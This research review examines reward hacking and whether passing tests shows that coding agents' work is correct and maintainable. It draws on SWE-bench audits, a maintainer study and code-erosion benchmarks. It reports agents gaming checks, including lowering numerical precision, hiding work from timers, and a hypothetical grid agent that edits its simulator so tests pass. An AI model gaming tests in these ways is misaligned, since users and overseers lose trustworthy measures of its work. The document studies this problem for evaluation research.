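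Checks in *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a speed benchmark for kernels, rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5 per cent, as exploits. The most common exploit, in 6.4 per cent of all submissions, was to calculate at a lower numerical precision than the task required and convert the result back to pass. This fits Theorem 1, since it shows that agents may give up some of an omitted quality, here precision, to gain more of a measured one, speed.

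Other speed gains were not real. In an early run of *CUDA-L1* (2025), which trained a model to write faster kernels, 82 of 250 programs put work in extra CUDA streams (queues of operations for the graphics chip), but the timer measured only the main stream. These programs appeared faster without sacrificing anything. The problem here was a large h for speed itself.

A capped reward can also leave an agent free to pursue a second reward in ways that harm the user. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a model trained on school mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for variety. The model learned to give the correct answer and then add irrelevant text, which raised its variety score but made the response less clear. The problem did not occur when a second model graded the whole response.

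### Is reward hacking inevitable?

Wang and Huang make a stronger claim in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, a preprint from March 2026. They argue from five axioms, which they consider minimal, that any optimised agent will put too little effort into qualities its evaluation does not cover. The preprint contains proofs and conjectures but no experiments.

Their agent divides a fixed budget of effort among N qualities, of which the evaluation covers K. Each quality depends only on the effort spent on it, with diminishing returns:

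qᵢ = gᵢ(eᵢ).

The user gives quality i a weight wᵢ, and the evaluation gives each covered quality a weight rᵢ. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation, rather than the user's own aims, drives the agent's behaviour. The agent then acts as if the weights were

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a covered quality, and
(1 − λ)wᵢ for an uncovered one.

Wang and Huang divide this effective weight by wᵢ to get a "distortion index", Dᵢ. Every uncovered quality has an index of 1 − λ, which is lower than that of any covered quality. Because the budget is fixed, uncovered qualities get less effort than the user would choose.

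Suppose a user values readability and passing tests equally, but the evaluation covers only the tests, with a weight of 1. Let λ be 0.5 and quality be the square root of effort. The index is then 1 for tests and 0.5 for readability, so the agent spends 80 per cent of its effort on tests and 20 per cent on readability, although the user would prefer an even split.

A quality's index is informative only when compared with the indices of the other qualities. One of Wang and Huang's own corollaries wrongly states that a covered quality with an index above 1 gets too much effort. In a counterexample with λ still at 0.5 and the same square roots, the user values three qualities equally, and two of them are covered, with weights of 10 and 1.01. The second quality has an index of 1.005, but the agent gives it about 3 per cent of its effort instead of the ideal third, because almost all the effort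 goes to the first.

Developers could calculate the index before training. For a test suite, they could change one quality of a program and see whether the score changes. Renaming every variable to a random letter leaves the score unchanged, so readability has no weight. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) implements the index in software for reward models, which are models that learn to grade answers as people would. Nadaf also proposed testing the index by leaving one quality out of a reward model's training, using the index to predict which quality will suffer, and then training a language model against that reward model. Nadaf had not run this experiment, so it does not yet show whether the index predicts real damage.

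### More tools, fewer checks?

Wang and Huang also argue that coverage collapses as agents gain tools. Each tool adds at least one quality, such as whether the agent used it correctly, and many pairs of tools add another, such as whether the output of one suits the other. With T tools, the number of qualities is at least

T + αT(T − 1)/2,

where α is the fraction of pairs that interact. If every pair interacts, 5 tools bring 15 qualities and 20 tools bring 210. A developer who writes two checks per tool would cover 10 of the 15 but only 40 of the 210, so coverage falls from 67 to 19 per cent. Keeping up would require the budget for checks to grow with the square of the number of tools.

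The count treats every interaction as equally important. It also assumes that each quality needs its own check, but a high score on a single measure can require many qualities at once. Wang and Huang reply that an overall score gives only one dimension of feedback, however sophisticated the evaluator. But suppose the score equals the worst of the N qualities, all equally valuable and equally hard to produce. An agent then maximises the score by dividing its effort evenly, which is what the user wants. A test of a whole program can work similarly, because one faulty step out of twenty may spoil the final output, but the test protects only qualities that affect that output.

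### The assumption outside the axioms

The claim of inevitability also depends on the equation qᵢ = gᵢ(eᵢ), which is not one of the five axioms. Under this equation, effort on one quality never improves another. Combined with a fixed budget, this makes measured and unmeasured work substitutes by assumption, so the model can't show that they must be substitutes in code.

Wang and Huang partly concede this. In a short passage on correlated qualities, they accept that an uncovered quality may "free-ride" on work done for a covered one, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. They maintain that this weakens the distortion without removing it, as long as some uncovered quality is imperfectly correlated with all the covered ones. (They use the word "complementarity" elsewhere for a different idea, that better coverage and a lower λ make each other more valuable.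 That has no bearing on whether readability improves with test scores.)

With a small change to their model, the distortion can disappear completely. Let measured quality be √e₁ and unmeasured quality be √(e₂ + s·e₁), where s is how much measured work also helps the unmeasured quality. The agent has one unit of effort and responds only to the score, so it puts all its effort into e₁. The user values the two qualities equally.

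| s | Best share of effort for measured work | Total quality at the best share | Total quality when the agent follows the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 69% | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 1.71 | 1.71 |

With no spillover, the agent's choice loses the user 29 per cent of the possible total. At s = 0.2 the loss is under 4 per cent. From about s = 0.38 upward there is no loss, because measured work improves the other quality so much that the user would also choose to put all the effort into measured work. The two qualities are still distinct at s = 0.5, since separate effort could improve one without the other. Finite evaluation therefore does not always lead to under-investment. Whether it does depends on the size of the spillover, which only experiments can measure.

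### A limit that does not depend on effort

A third theorem does not assume competition for resources. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that knows its environment very well and maximises a fixed reward based on outcomes. The designer would have to specify multiple safe outcomes in advance, because any particular one may turn out to be unattainable. The more outcomes this requires, the more information about the designer's wishes the reward must contain to keep the agent safe.

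Their example is an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could forbid either trick after noticing it, but listing all such tricks beforehand is difficult.

The main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This assumption fits ordinary tests poorly, because a function that sorts ten unseen lists correctly will probably sort the eleventh. Marklund and colleagues argue that even if outcomes fall into groups of equal value, the number of groups would still be unmanageable. Their argument is most relevant to very capable agents with control of live systems. The same paper gives more reason for hope about weaker agents,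 since it proves that limited optimisation of some imperfect reward can do better than no optimisation.

### Conditions that experiments could check

A finite set of checks works for correctness if the agent has no easier way to pass them than doing the work, so that h is small. Researchers can estimate h with tasks that honest work can't pass, such as those in *ImpossibleBench*, whose tests are deliberately wrong. A research version could shuffle the outcomes in a dataset so that no real effect remains, then measure how much more often an agent reports an effect than expected by chance. Developers would need to repeat the measurement with each new model. Wang and Huang conjecture, without a full proof, that sufficiently capable agents will start putting effort into weakening the evaluation itself.

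For readability, where h is large, only spillover can provide protection. Researchers could test for this by training one model on test results and saving copies during training. They would then time programmers modifying each copy's code without knowing which copy had written it. If code from later copies was quicker to change, the spillover would outweigh the competition for effort. For research agents, the same design could track the share of a paper's claims that agree with the experiment's logs. Either experiment should continue until the score levels off, since quality may not start to fall until late in training.

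A cap on the rewarded score helps only if the model has no other reward to pursue after reaching it. To test this, developers could train two copies of a model, one rewarded only for its pass rate and one also rewarded for speed, and compare the numerical precision and clarity of their code once both pass nearly every task. In research, one copy could earn its full reward for reproducing a published result, while the other could earn more the further it beat that result.

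Researchers could test the prediction about tools by giving the same model 5 tools and then 20, keeping the checks fixed, and counting errors that the checks do not cover. For a research agent, these errors might include unintended unit changes when data moves from a database to a plotting program.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that any gain in the proxy is a real gain if the robot leaves every omitted attribute unchanged and the proxy values the remaining attributes as the person does. They consider this hard to arrange in general because there are many omitted attributes and some are unknown. A software repository makes some of it easier because it records every changed line. Reviewers can compare versions to see whether memory use, security warnings or behaviour changed in parts that the task gave the agent no reason to touch. In research, they can check that the raw data and the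 original analysis plan are unchanged. Neither check covers the quality of new code or text, because there is no earlier version to compare it with.

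## How often is code that passes its tests correct and acceptable?

The effect of training on tests depends partly on how high an agent can score without producing the quality its user wants. Researchers have estimated this for existing agents by asking software maintainers to review patches that passed, and by running further tests on those patches. Most of this research uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI released in 2024 after engineers screened out tasks with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. The agent never sees the tests that determine its score.

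### What maintainers accept

A project's maintainers decide which proposed changes to merge into the official code. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported a study in which four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 changes written by GPT-5 and four of Anthropic's Claude models. The changes covered 95 of the 500 tasks. Two of the four maintain scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The other two maintain Sphinx, which generates documentation, and pytest, which runs tests.

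The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they would with a real contribution. They either accepted each change or asked for revisions and recorded the main reason. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written the change. This matters because maintainers of live projects often reject AI-written work for reasons unrelated to how well the code works. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that some maintainers closed such contributions because the author had broken the project's AI policy, or merely because the code looked AI-generated. Maintainers closed most of them without comment.

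The blinding was imperfect, since AI-written code has recognisable patterns and the maintainers might have remembered some of the human changes. In other respects the review was lenient, because METR deleted leftover debugging files from the agents' work and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, even though real projects often require tests.

### Allowing for inconsistent reviewers

Reviewers disagree with each other and with their own past decisions. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 reference patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of them.

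METR therefore divides each model's result by the result for the reference patches. If 60 of a model's 100 patches pass the tests and maintainers would accept 34, the raw gap is 26 points. All the reference patches pass the tests, so the test score stays at 60 per cent. Maintainers accept only 68 per cent of the reference patches, so the acceptance rate becomes 34/0.68, or 50 per cent, and the adjusted gap is 10 points.

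In the study, the average gap between the share of agents' patches that passed the tests and the share maintainers would accept was 34.9 percentage points, or 24.2 after adjusting for inconsistent reviewing. The adjusted gap has a standard error of 2.7, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The two gaps imply that about 58 per cent of the patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have accepted about 23 per cent, or 33 per cent after adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches, even after the adjustment. Without it, that share ranged from half to two-thirds depending on the model, according to the trade publication LeadDev.

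The adjustment depends on only 47 patches, so sampling error alone could put the true acceptance rate anywhere from about 55 to 81 per cent, and the adjusted gap anywhere from 16 to 30 points. The standard error of 2.7 doesn't include this uncertainty. The gap is also somewhat overstated if the maintainers recognised some reference patches and approved them without proper scrutiny. But inconsistent reviewing can't plausibly explain the whole gap.

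A laxer standard gives a similar result. The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being ready to merge. About 85 per cent of the human reference patches scored at least 80 per cent, so most of the rejected ones needed only small revisions. When METR counted every passing AI patch above that mark as a success, the raw gap was still 23.8 points.

### Wrong behaviour or poor style?

A maintainer may reject a change because it doesn't work, or because it works but is badly written. Only the first kind of rejection shows that code can pass its tests and still be incorrect. METR asked maintainers to distinguish three main reasons for rejection. Two concern behaviour: the change did not solve the problem or had bugs, or it broke other code. The third is poor quality, for example code that is verbose or ignores the project's conventions.

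Among patches that passed the tests, failure to solve the problem and poor code quality were both common enough to matter, and the mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had far more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 did not have many more accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its improvement was mostly that attempts that would previously have failed the tests now passed them, but maintainers rejected these for poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as the two newest Claude models, but maintainers found its code quality substantially worse.

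METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a person would take, at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Passing patches reviewed | Time horizon judged by tests | Time horizon judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
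| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

These estimates are rough because SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length. The differences between models in the last column are too small to interpret, but horizons are clearly longer when based on the tests than on the maintainers' judgments.

Many of the style rejections might disappear in ordinary use, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after review. METR considers it likely that better instructions would fix many of the remaining problems, and doesn't claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable code. The rejections for wrong behaviour are more serious, since a user who trusts the tests won't know anything needs fixing. But they are also less certain, because the maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks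 on the old versions of the code. They had to judge behaviour largely by reading, and may have missed some bugs and imagined others.

### Is the gap growing?

The acceptance rate rose over the period, but by 9.6 points a year less than the test score (standard error 5.5), a difference that is significant at the 10 per cent level but not at the usual 5 per cent. When METR dropped GPT-5 to keep only models that led the field at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1). The estimates show the gap widening by more than 20 points a year for Sphinx and pytest, but narrowing by 12 for scikit-learn.

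Even if the gap between the pass rate and the acceptance rate is really widening, passing patches may not be getting worse. If maintainers always accept half of what passes, a model that passes 30 per cent of tasks has a gap of 15 points and one that passes 60 per cent has a gap of 30. The number of passing patches roughly doubled between the oldest and newest models in the study, so a constant acceptance rate among passing patches could alone produce a trend about as large as the one METR measured.

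### Running more tests on accepted patches

Extra tests can confirm wrong behaviour without relying on a reviewer's opinion of the code. Researchers have used them for years on simpler benchmarks. In 2023, for example, EvalPlus gave two sets of short programming exercises 80 times as many tests.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined patches from three leading tools of the time. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original developers edited when they fixed the problem. When the researchers ran all of each project's test files, 7.8 per cent of the patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests failed.

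Wang and colleagues had a language model try to write tests that gave different results for a passing patch and the reference patch. It succeeded for 29.6 per cent of passing patches. A problem report often allows several reasonable solutions, so a difference is not necessarily an error. They inspected 77 of the patches that differed by hand and judged 28.6 per cent certainly wrong. From this they estimated that about 11 per cent of all passing patches were wrong, enough to inflate the tools' scores by about 6 points.

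One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, an algebra program. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating a point with real coordinates wrongly produced an error saying that imaginary coordinates were not permitted. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode. This removed the error, but SymPy then accepted imaginary coordinates too, a case the official tests didn't cover.

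*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to strengthen the tests in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 wrote tests for the code affected by each reference patch, including lines that earlier tests had not run. It then wrote faulty versions of the reference patch that still passed, and added tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8 per cent) of the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 agents with the highest scores at the end of 2025. The top score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent, and the agent that held it dropped to fifth place.

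The table compares these results with those of UTBoost, an earlier set of extra tests that Yu and colleagues ran on the same patches.

| Check | Passing patches rejected or judged wrong | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| UTBoost's tests | 1.0% | 0.7 points |
| All the developers' tests (Wang and colleagues) | 7.8% | 4.5 points |
| Generated tests and inspection (Wang and colleagues) | about 11% | about 6 points |
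| SWE-ABS, leaving out 53 doubtful tasks | 15.2% | 11.2 points |
| SWE-ABS, with those tasks corrected | 19.8% | 14.6 points |

The share of patches rejected depends heavily on how thoroughly researchers test them. On identical patches, UTBoost's tests rejected 1 per cent and those of Yu and colleagues rejected almost 20 per cent. The rise down the table therefore doesn't mean that agents became less reliable between 2025 and 2026. If the added tests are fair, each figure is a minimum, because more tests could expose further errors.

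Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 where their new tests unfairly demanded details specific to the reference patch. They corrected these by hand, but no outside team checked the corrections or the remaining tests. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) evaluated tests written by language models, requiring each set to reproduce the reported problem, accept correct patches and reject incorrect ones. The best system met all three requirements on only 9.2 per cent of tasks. Yu's tests were probably better, because the team had the reference patches to work from and corrected the tests afterwards, but some of their rejections may still be mistaken.

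In other cases, the user's intention is unclear. One task for Django, a framework for building websites, was about passing a password to a database program. The reference patch converts the password to text first. The original tests used only a text password, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. These patches fail if the password is stored as a number, which is a bug, but the task summary printed in *SWE-ABS* doesn't mention such passwords.

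Yu and colleagues classified 100 of the newly rejected patches by cause. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others. They suggest that training on tests encourages such shallow solutions, but their results can't establish this because they compared finished systems and did not vary the training. The agents could not see the tests, so most of these false passes are probably mistakes, like the sorting function that also removed duplicates, rather than deliberate gaming.

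Even on the highest estimate of wrong patches, about four in five passing patches survived, and the agents' new ranking resembled the original (a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean no change). Passing hidden tests is therefore fairly strong evidence of correctness but much weaker evidence that a maintainer would accept the code. If the patches in the maintainer study were wrong as often as those in *SWE-ABS*, wrong behaviour would account for about a third of the raw rejections. The comparison is rough because the patches came from different agents.

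### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also reject valid work, which makes agents look worse than they are. In the maintainer study, maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and the tests had rejected valid work in only one task. But the sample was small and not random, so the true rate of false rejections could be nearly one in five. A rate that high would roughly halve the 24-point gap, but it would not change the share of passing patches that maintainers rejected.

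A larger audit found many more unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. That is 82 flawed tasks, or about 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500, though The Decoder, a news site, reported 59.4 per cent as the share of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page from a research group that tracks AI progress, gives an earlier estimate of 5 to 10 per cent.

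In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one task is to add support for type hints to the code checker Pylint. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution fails if it gives the function a different name.

In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not request. For example, the developers of SymPy had fixed three problems with one function in a single change, and the benchmark included the tests for all three but described only one. Agents often fixed that problem but failed the tests for the other two.

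OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with larger changes in several programming languages, but later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents and human engineers separately reviewed the suspicious tasks among the 731 public ones. The agents' reviews, which a researcher checked, led to a count of 200 broken tasks, and the engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. The faults include overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading descriptions and tests that accept incomplete work. The engineers considered this last fault the main one in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, about as much as on SWE-bench Verified.

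### How both errors weaken the score

False passes raise the score and false rejections lower it, so the two can cancel out on average. They still make the score a worse guide to quality. Let c be the share of an agent's patches that are correct, r the share of correct patches that the tests reject, and f the share of wrong patches that they accept. Then

score = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)f.

Suppose the tests reject 10 per cent of correct patches (r = 0.10) and accept 15 per cent of wrong ones (f = 0.15), and 60 of an agent's 100 patches are correct. The tests accept 54 correct patches and 6 wrong ones, so the score matches the true rate of 60 per cent even though the tests gave the wrong result for 12 patches. If the agent improves until 80 patches are correct, the score rises only to 75 per cent. Each percentage-point increase in correct patches raises the score by 1 − r − f points, so both kinds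 of error make real improvement harder to see.

Datacurve, the company behind the DeepSWE benchmark, estimated how often SWE-bench Pro's tests misjudge code by running ten model configurations three times on 30 random tasks. VentureBeat reported that the tests accepted wrong work 8.5 per cent of the time and rejected correct work 24 per cent of the time. At those rates, a one-point rise in the percentage of work that is correct would raise the score by only about two-thirds of a point. The sample is small, a language model judged which patches were correct, and Datacurve has an interest in finding fault with a rival benchmark. DeepSWE's own error rates were about 1 per cent or less.

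The formula also gives a maximum score. If tests reject 24 per cent of correct patches at random, a perfect agent scores 76 per cent. Yet OpenAI reports that the best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. There is a similar puzzle with SWE-bench Verified. In April 2026 ofirpress, a co-creator of SWE-bench, wrote on the programmers' forum Hacker News that Anthropic had reached 93.9 per cent. Another commenter in the thread noted that this seemed to conflict with OpenAI's audit. A score of 93.9 per cent leaves about 31 failures, so the model must have passed at least 51 of the 82 flawed tasks.

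Some of the flawed tasks may be less unfair than the audit suggests, or a strong model may guess a missing name from the conventions of the surrounding code. Models can also use answers memorized from their training data, which is likely to include the code and release notes of the public projects that SWE-bench tasks come from. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its auditors considered almost impossible. One Django task required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter with this name around version 4.1. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions word for word.

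False rejections make the score a less accurate measure of quality. When a test checks details that the user never requested, a correct patch fails unless it happens to match them. A model that remembers the original patch will therefore outscore an equally skilled model that does not, but it will lose this advantage on a private project.

Unfair tests do similar damage in training. Suppose a model attempts the Pylint task eight times and writes eight correct patches, but only one happens to use the name `get_annotation`. Under the training rule described earlier, that patch gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each of the others gets about −0.4, so training makes seven correct patches less likely because they use a different name.

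### Scores in late 2026

By October 2026, high scores on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro did little to distinguish leading models, and OpenAI had advised against relying on either benchmark. Nobody appears to have repeated the maintainer review with models released in 2026, and the newest model in it, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was more than a year old. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports a caution from Joel Becker, one of the study's co-authors, that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so progress can quickly close even a tenfold gap. This is reasonable if the work that maintainers accept improves as fast as the work that passes tests, but the study estimated the difference between those rates too imprecisely to tell.

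The closest substitute for a new review is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote 150 tasks for it, and the criteria they would use to decide whether to merge a solution (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Tests check behaviour, and a language model judges qualities such as readability. A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero. Any other patch gets a score based on how many criteria it satisfies.

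In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3 per cent on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4 per cent on the 50 hardest. By 5 October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6 per cent on a set that also had 100 tasks, according to LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results. The two results are not strictly comparable because the later one comes from version 1.1. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that this version gives zero to runs in which the model unfairly looked up solutions online. The results still suggest that models are getting better at meeting maintainers' standards as well as at passing tests.

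FrontierCode's total score can't show how many failures are due to wrong behaviour. In one task, the agent had to replace every warning message in a program with a call to a new function. For long warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for only the first line and printed the rest the old way. The program's output was correct, but a later change to the function would affect only the first line of those warnings. The patch therefore failed an essential criterion and scored zero, the same as a patch that did not work at all.

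## Does code become easier to maintain as models pass more tests?

Maintainers in METR's study rejected many working patches for poor code quality, so pass rates don't measure maintainability. But models that pass more tests might also write more maintainable code, if both require the same skills. A first way to find out is to compare existing models and projects, without changing what anyone rewards.

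### Thirteen models compared

The most favourable evidence comes from a single-author preprint by Kadam from October 2026. He ranked thirteen current models by the share of problems they solved at the first attempt in programming contests held after 1 July 2026, too recently for any of the models to have seen the problems in training. He then measured the quality of the code each model wrote for other benchmarks. The table shows the correlation between each quality measure and the contest results, where 1 or −1 means the models fall on a straight line and 0 means there is no linear relation.

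| Measure of quality | Correlation with contest results |
|---|---|
| Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines, from an analyser | −0.96 |
| Quality rating from a language model | 0.90 |
| Share of programs that work and are secure (CWEval) | 0.95 |
| Share of programs that work and are secure (BaxBench) | 0.97 |
| Security issues per 1,000 lines, from an analyser | −0.97 |
| Efficiency, by processor instructions (EvalPerf) | 0.22 |
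| Efficiency, by running time (Mercury) | 0.15 |

Better contest results went with tidier and safer code, but hardly at all with faster code.

These correlations are very high, but the models differ less in quality than in contest results. Claude Opus 5.5 solved more than twice as many contest problems as the weakest of the four models that Kadam studied in depth, yet its code had only 27 per cent fewer maintainability issues per thousand lines (21.4 against 29.2). The models also form three clusters by contest results. Three closed models solved 67 to 70 per cent of the problems, seven leading open-weight models solved 41 to 62 per cent, and three smaller open models solved 22 to 28 per cent. Differences between the clusters can produce a correlation near 1 even if quality and contest results are unrelated within each cluster.

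Part of the relation between passing tests and security is automatic, because CWEval and BaxBench count a program only if it both works and is secure. A model that writes more working programs will therefore score higher even if the same fraction of them is secure. The analyser's count of security issues doesn't have this problem.

Kadam found a similar pattern on whole repositories. Models that added more features successfully in DeepSWE also produced better-structured code when they repeatedly extended a program (DeepSWE scores had a correlation of −0.97 with erosion, a measure of poor structure). In Kadam's data, efficiency also rose with capability, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 on two benchmarks. But both benchmarks test whether a model can make existing code faster on request. The function-level tests come closer to measuring how fast a model's code is by default.

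None of these results isolates the effect of training on tests. The thirteen models also differ in size, the text they learned from, the examples of good code their developers showed them, and how much training they received from human ratings. Any of these differences could cause both high pass rates and readable code. Kadam also cites a study of C# tasks in which correctness and structural quality were almost uncorrelated (0.075).

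### Agents that extend their own code

Maintainability matters when somebody has to change the code later, so it matters little for a contest answer, which is finished once it passes. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has 36 programming problems that grow over three to eight stages, with 196 stages in all. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code, at first only in Python files. Later the tool must also handle JavaScript and C++, match code by its structure, rewrite the matches automatically, and finally support Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through the first version has to rework it both times new languages are added.

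At each stage the agent receives the new requirements and its own earlier code, but no tests and no record of how it wrote that code. None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test in 14.8 per cent of stages.

Orlanski and colleagues track two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that either match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate the structure of other lines. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that lies in functions that are already complex. Its starting point is cyclomatic complexity (CC), which is roughly one plus the number of decisions in a function. Each function gets a "mass",

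mass = CC × √(lines of code),

and erosion is the mass of all functions with a CC above 10, divided by the mass of all functions.

Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 16 and 100 lines, and four functions with a CC of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 160 and the small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 160/240, or 67 per cent. A new feature needs four more decisions and 44 more lines. Both versions can pass the same tests, but erosion rises to 75 per cent if the agent adds the code to the large function and falls to 59 per cent if it puts the code in a new one.

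Agents often took the first route. Erosion rose in 77 per cent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 per cent. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function with a CC of 13. By the eighth and last stage, the function had grown to 240 lines and a CC of 92, because the agent had replaced a standard library for reading command-line options with a loop that repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options.

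The researchers applied the same measures to 473 Python projects on GitHub, with up to 30 past versions of each.

| | Agents | GitHub projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as eroded as the projects' code. Some of this difference probably comes from how the two were compared. The agents wrote small new programs, in which one long function can hold most of the complexity, while many of the GitHub projects are large and long maintained. Each step also adds a complete feature to an agent's program, while a step for a project is a single sampled commit, which may be much smaller. And the researchers drew some of the 137 patterns from wasteful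 code they had seen agents write, so the patterns may miss habits more typical of people. This choice of patterns doesn't explain the decline over time, though, because matches to them became only 0.3 per cent denser during the runs, while duplicated structure grew by 96 per cent.

### Do newer models write better-structured code?

Kadam's correlation of −0.97 suggests that erosion should fall steadily as models improve. Orlanski and colleagues, who tested models released before most of Kadam's, found a less consistent pattern. The table lists three developers' models from older to newer. A stage counts as solved here if the code passes all the tests for that stage, even if it now fails tests from earlier stages.

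| Model | Stages solved | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 21.9% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 26.0% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.5% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.1% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.3% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.9% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 9.7% | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 18.9% | 0.76 | 0.51 |

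OpenAI's newer models generally solved more stages and wrote much better-structured code. Kimi K2.6 solved nearly twice as many stages as its predecessor, but its code was slightly worse on both measures, and the newer Claude models showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. The increases in erosion for Claude and Kimi are small enough to be due to chance, but neither showed signs of the improvement seen in OpenAI's models.

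The correlation between stages solved and erosion is about −0.5 across all 15 models, but roughly zero without GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. A change OpenAI made between its models may therefore explain the correlation better than the pass rate does, though the published results don't show what that change was.

Models can write better-structured code than they do by default when instructed to. Orlanski and colleagues told three of the OpenAI models to avoid a list of wordy and over-engineered habits. Average erosion fell by 34 to 58 per cent and verbosity by 28 to 36 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives the reduction in initial levels as up to a third.) But the instructions mostly lowered the starting level rather than the rate of decline. Only GPT-5.4's code improved between the first stage and the last.

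The instructions also lowered test performance for two of the three models. The number of stages at which GPT-5.5 passed every test fell from 29 to 18, and for GPT-5.4 it fell from 21 to 18, while GPT-5.3 Codex stayed at 22. This could be because tidiness and correctness compete for effort, but three models and a few dozen solved stages are too few to establish that.

### Projects that adopted a coding agent

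Real projects have reviewers and automatic checks that might prevent this kind of decline. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied how open-source projects changed after their developers began using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They found 806 GitHub projects with a Cursor configuration file and treated the date of the first such file as the date of adoption, usually between August 2024 and March 2025. They compared these with 1,380 projects that had not adopted Cursor but had the same main programming language and a similar history of activity.

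Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose average complexity rises over a year from 100 to 150 in the adopting projects and from 100 to 120 in the comparison projects. Projects tend to grow anyway, so the method attributes only 30 of the 50 points to Cursor. This is valid if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without Cursor, an assumption known as parallel trends.

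Because projects adopted Cursor in different months, the researchers used a more elaborate version. They fitted a statistical model only to months in which a project was not using Cursor, accounting for each project's usual level, events that affected all projects in a given month, and factors such as size and number of contributors. They then used the model to predict each adopting project's figures without Cursor. The estimated effect is the average gap between the actual and predicted figures. As a check, they also estimated the effect in the months before adoption, when there should be none, and found nothing statistically significant.

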